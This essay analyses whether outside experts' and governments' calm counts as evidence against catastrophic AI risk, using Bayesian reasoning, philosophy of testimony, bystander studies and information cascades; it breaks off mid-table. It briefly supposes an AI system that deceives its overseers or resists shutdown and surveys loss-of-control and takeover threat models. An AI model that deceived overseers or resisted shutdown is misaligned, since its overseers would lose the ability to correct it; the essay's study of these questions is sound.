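# Is the lack of alarm among outside experts and rival states evidence against catastrophic AI risk?

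## The argument and how to test it

The argument from silence about artificial intelligence (AI) is that AI is unlikely to kill large numbers of people, because those who ought to notice such a danger are not alarmed. Historians reason the same way when they conclude that an event never happened because a writer who would have known of it does not mention it. In the AI case, the silent parties are academics, large firms and governments, including rival governments that share few loyalties. The concerned group consists of people who give catastrophic AI risk a high probability, many of whom share workplaces, funders or friends. Outside experts are AI researchers, forecasters, security specialists and others with relevant knowledge who do not belong to that group.

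No canonical text states the argument. People tend to make it in conversation, in a sentence or two, and a reasonable reconstruction has four steps:

1. If advanced AI were likely to kill large numbers of people, academics, governments and large firms would notice.
2. Having noticed, they would act alarmed: they would warn the public, spend heavily on prevention or hold the technology back.
3. They are not alarmed.
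4. So AI is probably not going to kill large numbers of people.

These steps are all about who believes what, whereas an object-level argument is about AI itself. This is a large part of the appeal of the argument from silence, because someone who cannot assess a technical paper can still see whether the government looks worried. A related thought, "I have never come across a good argument that AI is dangerous", needs to be treated separately. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, used probability theory to show that under certain conditions the lack of a good argument for a hypothesis does count against it. But only someone who has looked for the arguments can use that result, and the argument from silence is mostly useful to people who have not.

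The direct argument for catastrophic risk is that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people at most tasks, and developers cannot fully predict or control what goals a system acquires in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, gives a small example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place. A far more capable system with a wrong goal might deceive its overseers or resist shutdown to keep pursuing that goal. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) puts more weight on misuse, since a system that understands biology deeply could help a doomsday cult make a pandemic virus, and one company's safeguards do not apply to systems built by others. Critics answer that AI will never have the necessary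 capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Many deaths, extinction and loss of control

The argument's conclusion is about large numbers of deaths, but people easily confuse it with two other claims, that humanity will die out and that people will permanently lose control of AI. Nielsen uses "xrisk" as shorthand for the whole range of scenarios, while noting that some would kill hundreds of millions or billions of people without causing extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

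Extinction is one form of mass death, so it can't be more probable than mass death overall. Loss of control need not involve either. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists outcomes in which people survive but never regain control, from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity. Mass death can also happen without loss of control, since a terrorist's pandemic could kill a billion people while every AI system involved did exactly what its user asked. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that neither the AI literature nor other safety-critical industries supply a common and usable definition of loss of control.

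These differences matter for anyone counting who is silent. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a magazine essay by sceptics, treats extinction by a rogue AI as purely hypothetical but grants that massive death from the misuse of AI is a real possibility. A reader might count it as a sign that informed people are calm, though it offers no reassurance about the claim in step 4. It is just as easy to mistake precaution for alarm. According to the *Playbook*, California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers should identify and report, but a legislature can include it without expecting anyone to die.

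### When silence is evidence

Silence is evidence about a claim only if its likelihood depends on whether the claim is true. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) illustrates this with two cases. The first is Bertrand Russell's imagined china teapot, which orbits the sun and is too small for any telescope to find. The lack of evidence would be the same whether or not the teapot existed, so the fact that nobody has disproved it is no reason to believe in it. In the second case, a man accuses his wife of an affair and she says nothing. Her silence is evidence of an affair because a faithful wife would have been more likely to deny the charge than an unfaithful one with some reluctance to lie.

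Probability theory makes the difference exact. Write H for a hypothesis and e for an observation. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is then

P(H | e) / P(not-H | e) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(e | H) / P(e | not-H)]

The left side is the odds on H after the observation, and the first term on the right is the odds before it. The last term, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the observation if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged.

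A smoke alarm is a convenient example. A guest wakes at night, smells something faint and puts the chance of a serious fire at one in ten, or odds of 1:9. The alarm is silent. Ahrens (2019) found in *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* that alarms, where present, operated in 88% of the reported fires large enough to set them off. So if there is such a fire, the chance of silence is about 0.12. If there isn't, it is, say, 0.99, allowing for an occasional false alarm. The likelihood ratio is 0.12 / 0.99, or about 0.12, which lowers the odds of a fire from 1:9 to about 1:74, a probability of a little over 1%.

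That calculation assumes that the house has an alarm. Ahrens found that only 74% of homes with reported fires had one. A guest who has not checked for an alarm should therefore put the chance of silence during a fire at about 0.35, and silence then lowers the probability of a fire only to just under 4%. If the guest knows that the battery is dead, silence is equally likely with or without a fire, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at one in ten, however long the silence lasts.

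Let a be the probability of alarm if the danger is real and b the probability of alarm if it is not. The likelihood ratio of silence is (1 − a) / (1 − b), which is below 1 exactly when a is larger than b. Silence is therefore evidence against a danger only to the extent that alarm would have been more likely if the danger were real. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses the same reasoning against the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which Donald Rumsfeld invoked when United Nations inspectors failed to find banned weapons in Iraq. If the inspectors were more likely to find suspicious buildings in a country with such weapons than in one without, then searching and finding no such buildings was evidence that Iraq had no such weapons. Stephens adds that this does not settle how strong the evidence is, or what to believe given all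 the other evidence.

The rule applies to both sides of the AI dispute. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, told a congressional hearing that the absence of sabotage by Japanese-Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent member of the concerned group, criticizes this testimony in an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He argues that if sabotage would have been evidence of a conspiracy, its absence must be evidence against one, however slight. By the same reasoning, the concerned group can say that outsiders' calm means little, but it cannot treat the calm as a further bad sign without showing that calm is more likely when the danger is real. Likewise, a doubter who found the calm reassuring must become less reassured if it ends.

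Silence and alarm need not shift the odds by the same amount. A faulty smoke alarm might go off in 10% of fires and on 1% of nights without one. Its silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91, so it barely lowers the odds of a fire. If it goes off, the odds rise tenfold. Someone may consistently hold that governments' silence was always weak evidence against catastrophic AI risk and that their alarm would be strong evidence for it.

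### What the argument depends on

Historians have long had to judge arguments from silence, which infer that an event did not happen because no report of it exists. The philosopher Timothy McGrew proposed asking whether the silent author would have noticed the event, whether he would then have recorded it, and whether the record would have survived to reach us. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an estimate of how likely we would be to have a report if the event had happened. Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, works through examples that start from even odds. If each of the three probabilities is 0.9, silence raises the probability that the event did not happen from 0.5 to 0.79. If each is 0.67, that probability stays below 0.6, so the argument can be rather weak even when each of its three assumptions is fairly likely.

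Milstead's own case is weaker still, because the silence is second-hand. The Victorian critic Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a bishop of the early second century, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, since the later church historian Eusebius never mentions that Papias referred to them. For a reference to reach us, Papias had to notice the Gospels and write about them, and his writing had to survive long enough for Eusebius to read it. Eusebius then had to notice the reference and record it, and his own work had to survive. With six links at 0.6 each, the silence hardly changes the probability that Papias knew the Gospels. Most people who find the calm of scientists reassuring are in a similar position. They infer it from the lack of newspaper reports of scientists panicking, without having asked any scientists, so their evidence also depends on what journalists notice and report.

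Applied to AI, McGrew's test becomes two questions about outsiders, whether they would notice the danger and whether they would speak. On the first, Stephens argues that somebody must have searched. If no one has tested a drug for side effects, the lack of reported side effects is not even slight evidence that it is safe. Searching doesn't help either if a friend is covering up bear tracks in the snow, since the searcher will find none whether or not a bear has been there. So it matters how many outside experts have examined the question of catastrophe, as distinct from working on AI in general. It also matters whether a community has what the philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls epistemic coverage, meaning that it would reliably discover such a fact and pass it on. The danger in dispute lies largely in systems that do not exist yet, so outsiders would mostly have to forecast it rather than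 observe it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drawing on evidence from before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to bring about loss of control.

Whether those who notice would speak depends on what they want their audience to believe. Young and colleagues had 325 people read dialogues about a politician who ignores a question on the results of a tax reform. When the question was whether the reform had made the nation richer, which a member of the government would be glad to confirm, readers took the silence as a sign that it had not, but when the question was whether the reform had worsened the nation's debt, they took it as a sign that it had. They drew stronger conclusions when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member with no access to the figures, and when the politician was in Parliament, where lying was illegal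 in the scenario.

This result complicates step 3, because silence can be evidence in either direction. A company that sells AI would like to deny that its product might kill people, so its refusal to do so when asked would be a reason for worry. A professor with nothing at stake who says nothing may have no opinion. The politician in the experiment was also asked a direct question, but most outside experts have not been. Their silence is therefore much weaker evidence than a refusal to answer would be.

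The strength of the evidence also depends on how independently people reached their views. Suppose the guest's house has two smoke alarms, each with a 12% chance of staying quiet in a serious fire. If they work separately, the chance that both stay quiet is 0.12 × 0.12, or under 1.5%. If both depend on a single sensor, the chance is still 12%, and the second alarm adds nothing. A hundred calm institutions that base their views on one another's resemble alarms that share a sensor. The same reasoning applies to the people who are worried about AI risk, since they read and employ one another.

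All of this assumes that outsiders are silent, which was never quite true. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Still, step 3 described most governments fairly as late as July 2025, when Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) described policymakers as inclined to dismiss such concerns as "overblown and speculative". The commentary also noted approvingly that policymakers had moved away from the subject at that year's international AI summit in Paris.

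The situation changed greatly during 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations, included a separate section on loss of control and reported that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* listed assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities. Making a risk a research priority falls short of being alarmed by it, so anyone who uses the argument now has to check step 3 again, separately for researchers, governments and firms.

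## Why silence could count against the danger

People constantly draw conclusions from what they have not heard, and they are usually right. Someone who has read nothing about the New York Yankees moving to Connecticut can be confident that the baseball team still plays in New York. Logicians often call this reasoning a fallacy, the argument from ignorance, but they allow exceptions. According to *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations*, scholars accept such an argument about a claim p when "if p were true, then p would be known to be true".

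The philosopher Sanford Goldberg set out the conditions for the exception in the book *Relying on Others* (2010) and in a chapter called *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Some informants must follow the subject, be good at discovering and reporting the relevant kind of facts, and have had enough time to do so. The person drawing the conclusion must be someone their reports would reach, and must have heard nothing. The Yankees example meets all of these conditions, because reporters follow the team every day, a new stadium would take years to build, and even people who avoid sport would see the headlines.

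The philosopher Neil Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, gives an example in which the same reasoning fails. A 2006 study dated the Bronze Age eruption of the Santorini volcano to between 1627 and 1600 BCE. If researchers had since moved the date to around 2500 BCE, most people would not know. Specialists would have published the correction, but newspapers would have had little reason to report it. A layperson who sees the new date in an online video therefore can't reject it merely because it is unfamiliar.

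The two cases differ in their likelihood ratios. Suppose the public would have a 95% chance of hearing a general alarm if AI were likely to kill large numbers of people, and a 5% chance if it were not. Silence would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.05, and someone who had put the probability of danger at 10% should lower it to about 0.6%. If AI is more like Santorini, and the chance of hearing about a real danger is only 10%, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.95 and the estimate falls only to about 9.5%. The argument from silence is strongest if AI danger resembles the Yankees' stadium, and there is a serious case that it does.

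### Levy's three conditions

Levy's paper, in the journal *Analysis*, is a reply to another philosopher, Hrishikesh Joshi. They disagree about when laypeople who cannot assess the science themselves may trust experts. Ava Thomas Wright, building on John Stuart Mill's defence of free speech, had argued that laypeople may trust experts only if the experts can answer every objection that might undermine their claims. Wright concluded that nobody should censor even silly objections, since laypeople cannot tell them from serious ones. Joshi goes further, arguing that experts must actually answer poor objections in public. He also thinks this requirement protects experts themselves, because each knows the evidence only in a very narrow field and has to trust colleagues about everything else.

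Levy replies that this standard is impossible to meet. Someone who cannot tell a good objection from a bad one cannot tell a good answer from "smoke and mirrors" either, so watching experts give answers would not help. Fortunately, he argues, laypeople do not need to watch. They can rely on a relative of Goldberg's principle: if that were a good objection, experts would have dealt with it by now. A layperson may reason this way if three beliefs are justified:

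1. If the objection deserved an answer, experts would have answered it.
2. If it were good enough to change expert opinion, it would have changed it.
3. If expert opinion had changed, the layperson would have heard.

When all three hold, even strong evidence that experts have ignored an objection is no reason to worry about the objection. Many people reason in a similar way about AI catastrophe. They have heard the argument for it and cannot find the flaw, but they assume that somebody qualified would have raised the alarm if the argument were sound. On Joshi's view, they would be entitled to that assumption only if experts had visibly refuted the argument. On Levy's view, they may be entitled to it anyway, so his paper is the best philosophical support for the argument from silence.

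How well does AI fit the conditions? Experts have answered the argument for catastrophe, and several well-known academics published replies in the autumn of 2026 alone. These replies do not show that the argument is right, since experts can answer an argument they reject. But doubters can no longer say that experts never thought the argument worth their time.

It is harder to judge whether a good argument would have changed expert opinion, because it is unclear who the experts are. Levy starts from the premise that experts are reliable and infers that they respond properly to objections. In climate science it is fairly obvious who those experts are, but no established discipline has a record of predicting what systems more capable than people will do. If the relevant experts are the people who have spent years on that question, many of them are already alarmed. If they are AI researchers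 in general, most of them work on something else, and by Joshi's own account of specialisation they would have to trust others about catastrophe much as laypeople do. Doubters who rely on the calmer group need a reason for choosing it other than that it is calmer.

AI researchers in general are also less calm than the argument assumes. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, a member of the concerned group, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. The question combined extinction with outcomes in which people survive, so the answers are not estimates of mass death. They still make it hard to claim that the case for catastrophic risk has not changed expert opinion.

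The remaining condition is that the public would hear about a change in expert opinion. Levy limits this coverage to the "broad outlines" of beliefs that are central to public policy, which leaves out esoteric subjects and precise details. For example, climate scientists estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by between 2.5 and 4 degrees Celsius. A layperson could dismiss a video claiming that the planet is not warming at all, because they would already have heard if scientists had reached that conclusion, but they could not dismiss a video for that reason if it put the range at 2.45 to 3.98 degrees.

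The possibility that AI will kill large numbers of people is clearly a broad outline, which counts in favour of the argument from silence, but the size of the risk may be a detail. If most AI researchers came to expect a catastrophe, newspapers would surely report it. They might not report that the typical researcher's estimate had risen from 1% to 5%, although a 5% chance of mass death would justify far more precaution than a 1% chance. Silence in the press is therefore decent evidence that experts do not regard catastrophe as the likely outcome, but much weaker evidence that they regard the risk as negligible.

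### Why states and firms look like good detectors

Levy writes about scientific experts, but people who use the argument from silence usually include governments and large firms too. These seem in some ways better placed than professors to detect a danger. They can afford to hire researchers, buy hardware and run their own tests. Intelligence agencies can learn what a foreign laboratory has found and kept secret, which no academic can do. The companies that build the most capable systems employ much of the world's technical talent and are the first to see how those systems behave.

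They also have a great deal to lose. Institutions often ignore dangers that fall on other people. A tobacco executive, for example, could deny that cigarettes cause cancer and avoid the risk by not smoking. But an engineered pandemic or an AI system that no one could control would threaten ministers, generals, shareholders and their children along with everyone else, so even a government that cared only about staying in power would want to know about it.

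The doubter's best point, though, is that outsiders have no loyalty to the concerned group. A critic can explain that group's alarm by its shared friends, funders and employers, but an official in Beijing has no such ties and would not lose a job or a grant by contradicting the group. If the danger were plain to anyone who looked, people without those ties should see it too. Outsiders also have different motives. An AI company may want to hide a danger in its products, but a newspaper suing the company over copyright would gladly publish it, an insurer would want to exclude it from policies, and a rival government could use it to embarrass the company's home country.

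This variety gives the argument much of its force, even if no single institution is a very good detector. Suppose that academics, the American government, the Chinese government and large firms would each have a 50% chance of sounding the alarm if the danger were real, and a 5% chance if it were not. Silence from one of them has a likelihood ratio of 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.53, which lowers a 10% estimate of the danger to about 5.5%. If all four are silent and they formed their views separately, the ratio is 0.53 to the fourth power, or about 0.08, and the estimate falls below 1%. A doubter needs to believe only that the four do not all overlook the same thing for the same reason, not that governments are wise. If they do because they are copying one another, which economists call an information cascade, the estimate rises back towards 5.5%.

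This case is weaker for states, because Goldberg's account depends on informants who report what they discover, and intelligence agencies keep most of what they discover secret. The public would have to infer what a government knows from its actions, such as what it restricts or funds, just as economists try to use interest rates to infer what investors expect.

The other weakness is that spying can reveal the results of a laboratory's safety tests, but not whether a forecast will come true. States' advantage over outside academics is therefore much greater when the question is whether a particular system has behaved dangerously than when it is whether the disputed forecast is right.

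### What the sceptics of autumn 2026 argue

Public doubts about catastrophic risk became much more detailed in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed in a post that drew 37 million views, and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Amid so much public alarm, the best-known sceptics mostly made arguments about AI itself or the people raising the alarm, and hardly ever cited anyone's silence as evidence.

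The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, responded within days in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He accepts that people at the leading companies sincerely hold this view. His main objection is that he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how machines would kill every human being, even if they were superintelligent and wanted to take over. The best attempt he knows of is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he finds its account of how AI would extinguish humanity weak and meandering. He thinks the concerned group underrates human beings and knows nothing about how wars work.

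That is a version of "I have never come across a good argument", and Eva and Hartmann's result supports that reasoning only for people who have searched for one. Marcus has searched, having reviewed the book at length for the *Times Literary Supplement*, so his failure to find a convincing route to extinction is some evidence that nobody has one. His readers can use this evidence only if they trust his search. He comes closest to citing other people's lack of alarm when he mentions that a *New York Times* reviewer likened the book to Scientology, and he immediately adds that his own review was kinder.

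Marcus is calm about a specific prediction, that AI will kill all humans by 2030, which his article denies. Less than a month later, he told Fox Business that AI will cause deaths and that companies cannot be left to police themselves, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. He gave no figure for the deaths, so the interview does not show that he expects mass casualties, but neither statement denies that AI could cause them.

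Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, is more dismissive. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous" and declines Alexander's challenge to a public debate because, he says, debates reward showmanship and reduce complex issues to two sides. Levy would presumably agree that a lay audience could not tell who had won. Pinker's long follow-up essay in November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander helped write, in which a superintelligent system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

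Pinker argues that the catastrophe scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity of power that runs from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs only the common-sense claim that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of the human level. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two others on a table. They did, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. This record is a strong reason not to count on progress stopping. It has less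 bearing on Pinker's point about experiment, since even a brilliant system might have to run slow experiments before it could build a working weapon.

None of this depends on who else is worried, but both men also question the standing of the people who are. Marcus sees little reason to credit AI developers with expertise outside their technical field. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, introduces an interview with Pinker by asking where such precise-sounding odds of extinction come from. The journalist Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, describes the people who trade these estimates as a very strange niche community, though he does not dismiss their warnings. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, attributes the whole story to the AI industry.

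Points like these differ from the argument from silence, though the two are easy to confuse. If the concerned group's alarm is worthless as evidence, that only returns readers to the estimate of the risk they held before hearing it. To go lower, they would need further evidence, such as silence from people who would have noticed a real danger.

In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), the blogger Alex Wennerberg asks why so few people outside the concerned group believe predictions of AI catastrophe, without judging whether the predictions are true. He comes closest to describing the reactions that the argument from silence relies on. At a book talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry, Wennerberg asked why activists worried about extinction and activists opposed to data centres have so little to do with each other, and the audience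 laughed. The laughter is very weak evidence about AI, since nobody would expect the audience at a book talk to be the first to detect a danger of this kind.

Wennerberg's other observation applies the argument from silence to the people who are worried about AI. In a long and carefully qualified post in November, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that there was maybe a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop his readers from going about life normally, because they were dead, enslaved or caught up in the collateral damage. Wennerberg says that he and most other people would be out of their minds if they believed anything of the sort. He implies that people who expected a catastrophe would act alarmed, and that the worried group does not.

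Wennerberg himself rightly stops short of the conclusion, and presumes that the researchers are sincere. A calm manner is evidence about whether someone believes a prediction, and it is evidence about the prediction itself only insofar as that person's belief is. Even as evidence of insincerity it is weak, since surgeons and soldiers learn to stay calm when lives are at stake. He also describes members of the protest group Stop AI who chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, so some people who expect a catastrophe do act as he thinks they would.

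Doubters can still cite Marcus and Pinker in the argument from silence, as two informed people who looked at the case for extinction risk and were not persuaded. But then each counts as one unconvinced expert, and a reader who can follow their reasons would learn more from the reasons themselves.

### When coverage only seems to exist

Levy concedes that a person has coverage only if the experts really are reliable and news of their changes of mind really does circulate, however confident that person feels. Someone who dismisses bad objections to good science may have exactly the same thoughts as someone who dismisses good objections to bad science. Levy thinks people have to live with this, since nobody can manage without trusting experts. A reader therefore cannot settle whether silence about AI risk is good evidence by relying on a feeling of being well informed.

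Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, raises a related worry about how arguments end. The philosopher Douglas Walton held that people are entitled to close a question through a process of argument that follows certain norms. Hundleby treats coverage as a special case at the edge of this account, because it lets people dismiss a surprising claim with hardly any exchange. That is reasonable for a rumour about a baseball team. But Walton regarded arguments from ignorance as presumptions, which hold only until someone gives a reason to reopen the question, and he considered it a fallacy to treat them as final proof. So "I would have heard" may justify not looking into AI risk for now, but it does not justify refusing to listen to someone who has.

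People inside an epistemic bubble, a social circle that leaves out relevant sources, make the same inference with the same confidence. Someone whose friends and news feeds never mention AI risk will sincerely think that they would have heard about it if it were serious. Someone worried about AI risk who reads mostly people who share that worry may think that if there were a good answer to the argument for catastrophe, somebody would have posted it by now. Both are applying Levy's principle, and both may be wrong to assume that the news would have reached them.

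A bubble of this kind can also be hard to leave, for a reason that resembles the dogmatism paradox. Saul Kripke first posed the paradox, and Gilbert Harman gave it its best-known form. If I know that something is true, then any evidence against it must be misleading, so it seems that I may ignore all such evidence from now on. Harman answered that new evidence can destroy the knowledge that would have entitled me to ignore it. Similarly, a person might discount each warning about AI because their trusted sources have not carried it, and then go on believing that there have been no credible warnings. No warning from any other source can then change their mind. When a trusted source does carry a warning, they have to give up the premise that they would have heard a credible warning and had not.

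A simple way to partly check whether coverage is real is to test it on something that has already happened. Someone who had never heard of the 2024 survey's results, and who assumed that researchers regard the danger as fanciful, had missed a major report on the very subject they expected to hear about.

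## Why silence could be expected even if the danger is real

An outsider may be silent about a danger because they have not noticed it, or because they have noticed it and kept quiet. If they have a 50% chance of noticing a real danger and a 50% chance of speaking up once they notice, the chance that they raise the alarm is only 25%. If the chance of a false alarm is 5%, silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 / 0.95, or about 0.79, and lowers a 10% estimate of the danger only to about 8%.

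### Why experts might not notice

Experts may be silent about a danger because no field is responsible for studying it. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave this explanation in *AI Timelines* (Karnofsky, 2021). He had estimated that AI powerful enough to transform society had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and he expected readers to wonder why experts were not discussing it. He answered that there was no field of experts on when such AI will arrive. The question draws on AI research, neuroscience, economics, history and probability theory, and no job or credential qualifies anyone to answer all of it. It may not even suit a university department, since it is more like predicting who will win an election than studying how voters and governments interact. Karnofsky did not want to leave the forecast to AI researchers either.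 He compared that to relying on solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change.

If Karnofsky is right, every discipline could overlook the danger without anyone being foolish or afraid. An economist might assume that computer scientists had checked whether such systems were possible, while the computer scientists left the consequences to economists. Karnofsky was writing about when these systems would arrive, but the question of whether they would kill anyone crosses at least as many disciplines. But his explanation has become weaker since 2021. The International AI Safety Report now has a section on loss of control, so assessing the danger is part of some people's work.

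Failed forecasts also made the question disreputable. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. This did not happen, and funders twice lost patience with the field. The computer scientist David Krueger describes the after-effects in the *New Scientist* article *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* (Krueger, 2023). Before 2012 he did not expect to see human-level AI in his lifetime. He knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but he assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry about extinction.

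After ten years in the field, Krueger concluded that the main reasons for researchers' silence were cultural and historical. Several waves of excitement had come to nothing, so by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had turned to narrower tasks such as self-driving cars. When people outside the field raised the worry again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their fears science fiction, although many researchers did not know the arguments themselves. As a young man, Krueger had taken researchers' lack of alarm as a sign that there was no danger, because they seemed best placed to notice one. If his colleagues reasoned the same way, they were reassured by each other's lack of alarm, and none of them had checked whether it was justified.

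Krueger has a motive to find unflattering explanations for other people's calm. He helped set up the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, and Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* reports his view that human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has less of a motive, since he was explaining his own lack of terror in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* But he too suspects that decades of broken promises have conditioned many of his brilliant colleagues to laugh at fears about AI, regardless of what the systems can now do.

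Researchers who had heard for fifty years that human-level AI was twenty years away had good reason to distrust such forecasts. That distrust stops people noticing a danger only if it outlasts the conditions that justified it, for example if they keep ignoring new systems because the old ones disappointed them.

### The smoke-filled room

People may also fail to report a danger that is in plain view. In a famous experiment, *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968), the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that soon began to fill with smoke. They compared three conditions:

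- Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke.
- Of the students who sat with two actors pretending not to care, 10% reported it.
- When three ordinary students sat together, somebody reported it in three groups out of eight, or 38%.

If three students each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and acted separately, at least one would report it 98% of the time. In the experiment, groups of three were much less likely to report it than a single student, so the silence of three people who can see one another may be weaker evidence of safety than the silence of one person alone. Suppose a guest thinks there is a 10% chance that the next room is full of smoke, and that nobody would report smoke if there were none. A lone student in a smoky room would stay silent 25% of the time, so silence from that student lowers the guest's estimate to about 2.7%. Three students together would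 stay silent 62.5% of the time, so their silence lowers it only to about 6.5%. These figures are rough because the experiment had only eight groups of three.

The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which people hide or doubt their own worry because everyone else looks calm. Each student tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, and nobody realises that the others are also hiding their worry. People who doubt their worry, rather than just hide it, may not recognise the danger at all. The students seem to have doubted theirs a good deal. Those who had stayed put told the experimenters that they had taken the smoke for steam, vapour from the air conditioning, or even a gas meant to make them answer truthfully.

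In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the experiment to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a very wide range of tasks. He emphasizes the fear of looking foolish. He points out that a ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false, yet people walk out when an alarm rings and hesitate when they see smoke. He thinks this is because an alarm creates common knowledge: everyone has heard it and knows that everyone else has too, so nobody will be embarrassed by leaving.

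Yudkowsky argues that AI will never provide such an alarm, because people will always be able to dispute what a breakthrough means. When a computer beat the best human players at Go, anyone could reply that Go had turned out to be easier than expected. He also describes a conference panel at which most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two others stayed quiet. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two people answered, both tentatively. Yudkowsky concluded that the panelists had sounded confident to please the audience, not because they had worked out a forecast. This is one man's account of one panel, but it shows how a group can appear to agree more than its members actually do.

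An official who feared that AI would kill everyone on Earth would have had reason to expect embarrassment from saying so. Krueger's article begins with a White House briefing in 2023 at which the press secretary could not help laughing when a reporter asked about that fear.

The experiment's result may not always hold outside a laboratory. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of real street conflicts in three places. At least one bystander stepped in during about 90% of the conflicts, and this was most likely when the most people were present. But a street fight is easy to recognize, whereas smoke from a vent could be steam. Pluralistic ignorance should matter most when a danger is ambiguous, and the danger from future AI systems is more ambiguous than either a fight or smoke.

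The security specialist Bruce Schneier thinks people will see new security risks coming. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), he quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who predicts that merely annoying and then belligerent machines will appear long before truly dangerous ones. Yudkowsky could accept all of this and still doubt that people would agree on what the annoying machines meant. He and Schneier disagree about whether a series of debatable warnings eventually makes it safe to speak up.

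Yudkowsky wrote that there would never be a time before the end when people could discuss the imminence of AGI and act on it without fear of looking stupid. Events in the autumn of 2026 count against this. By September, Evan Hubinger could keep his job at Anthropic after telling the public how likely he thought AI was to kill everyone. Some embarrassment surely remains, especially for officials. But as people have less to fear from speaking, their continued calm becomes better evidence of what they think.

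### How a few early choices can settle everyone's view

People may also stay calm because they reasonably trust the judgement of others. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed how this trust can lead a whole crowd into error. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices, so many can agree based on little evidence.

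Suppose a new technology is dangerous, but people at first think danger and safety equally likely. Each person privately gets one piece of evidence, which points the right way two times out of three. They decide in turn whether to raise the alarm, seeing earlier people's choices but not their evidence. Anyone who finds the overall evidence evenly balanced follows their own piece. The first two people happen to get evidence that wrongly points to safety.

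| Person | Own evidence | What earlier choices reveal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Nothing | Stay calm |
| 2 | Safe | One piece of evidence for safety | Stay calm |
| 3 | Dangerous | Two pieces of evidence for safety | Stay calm |
| 4 | Dangerous | Still only two, because person 3 would have stayed calm either way | Stay calm |

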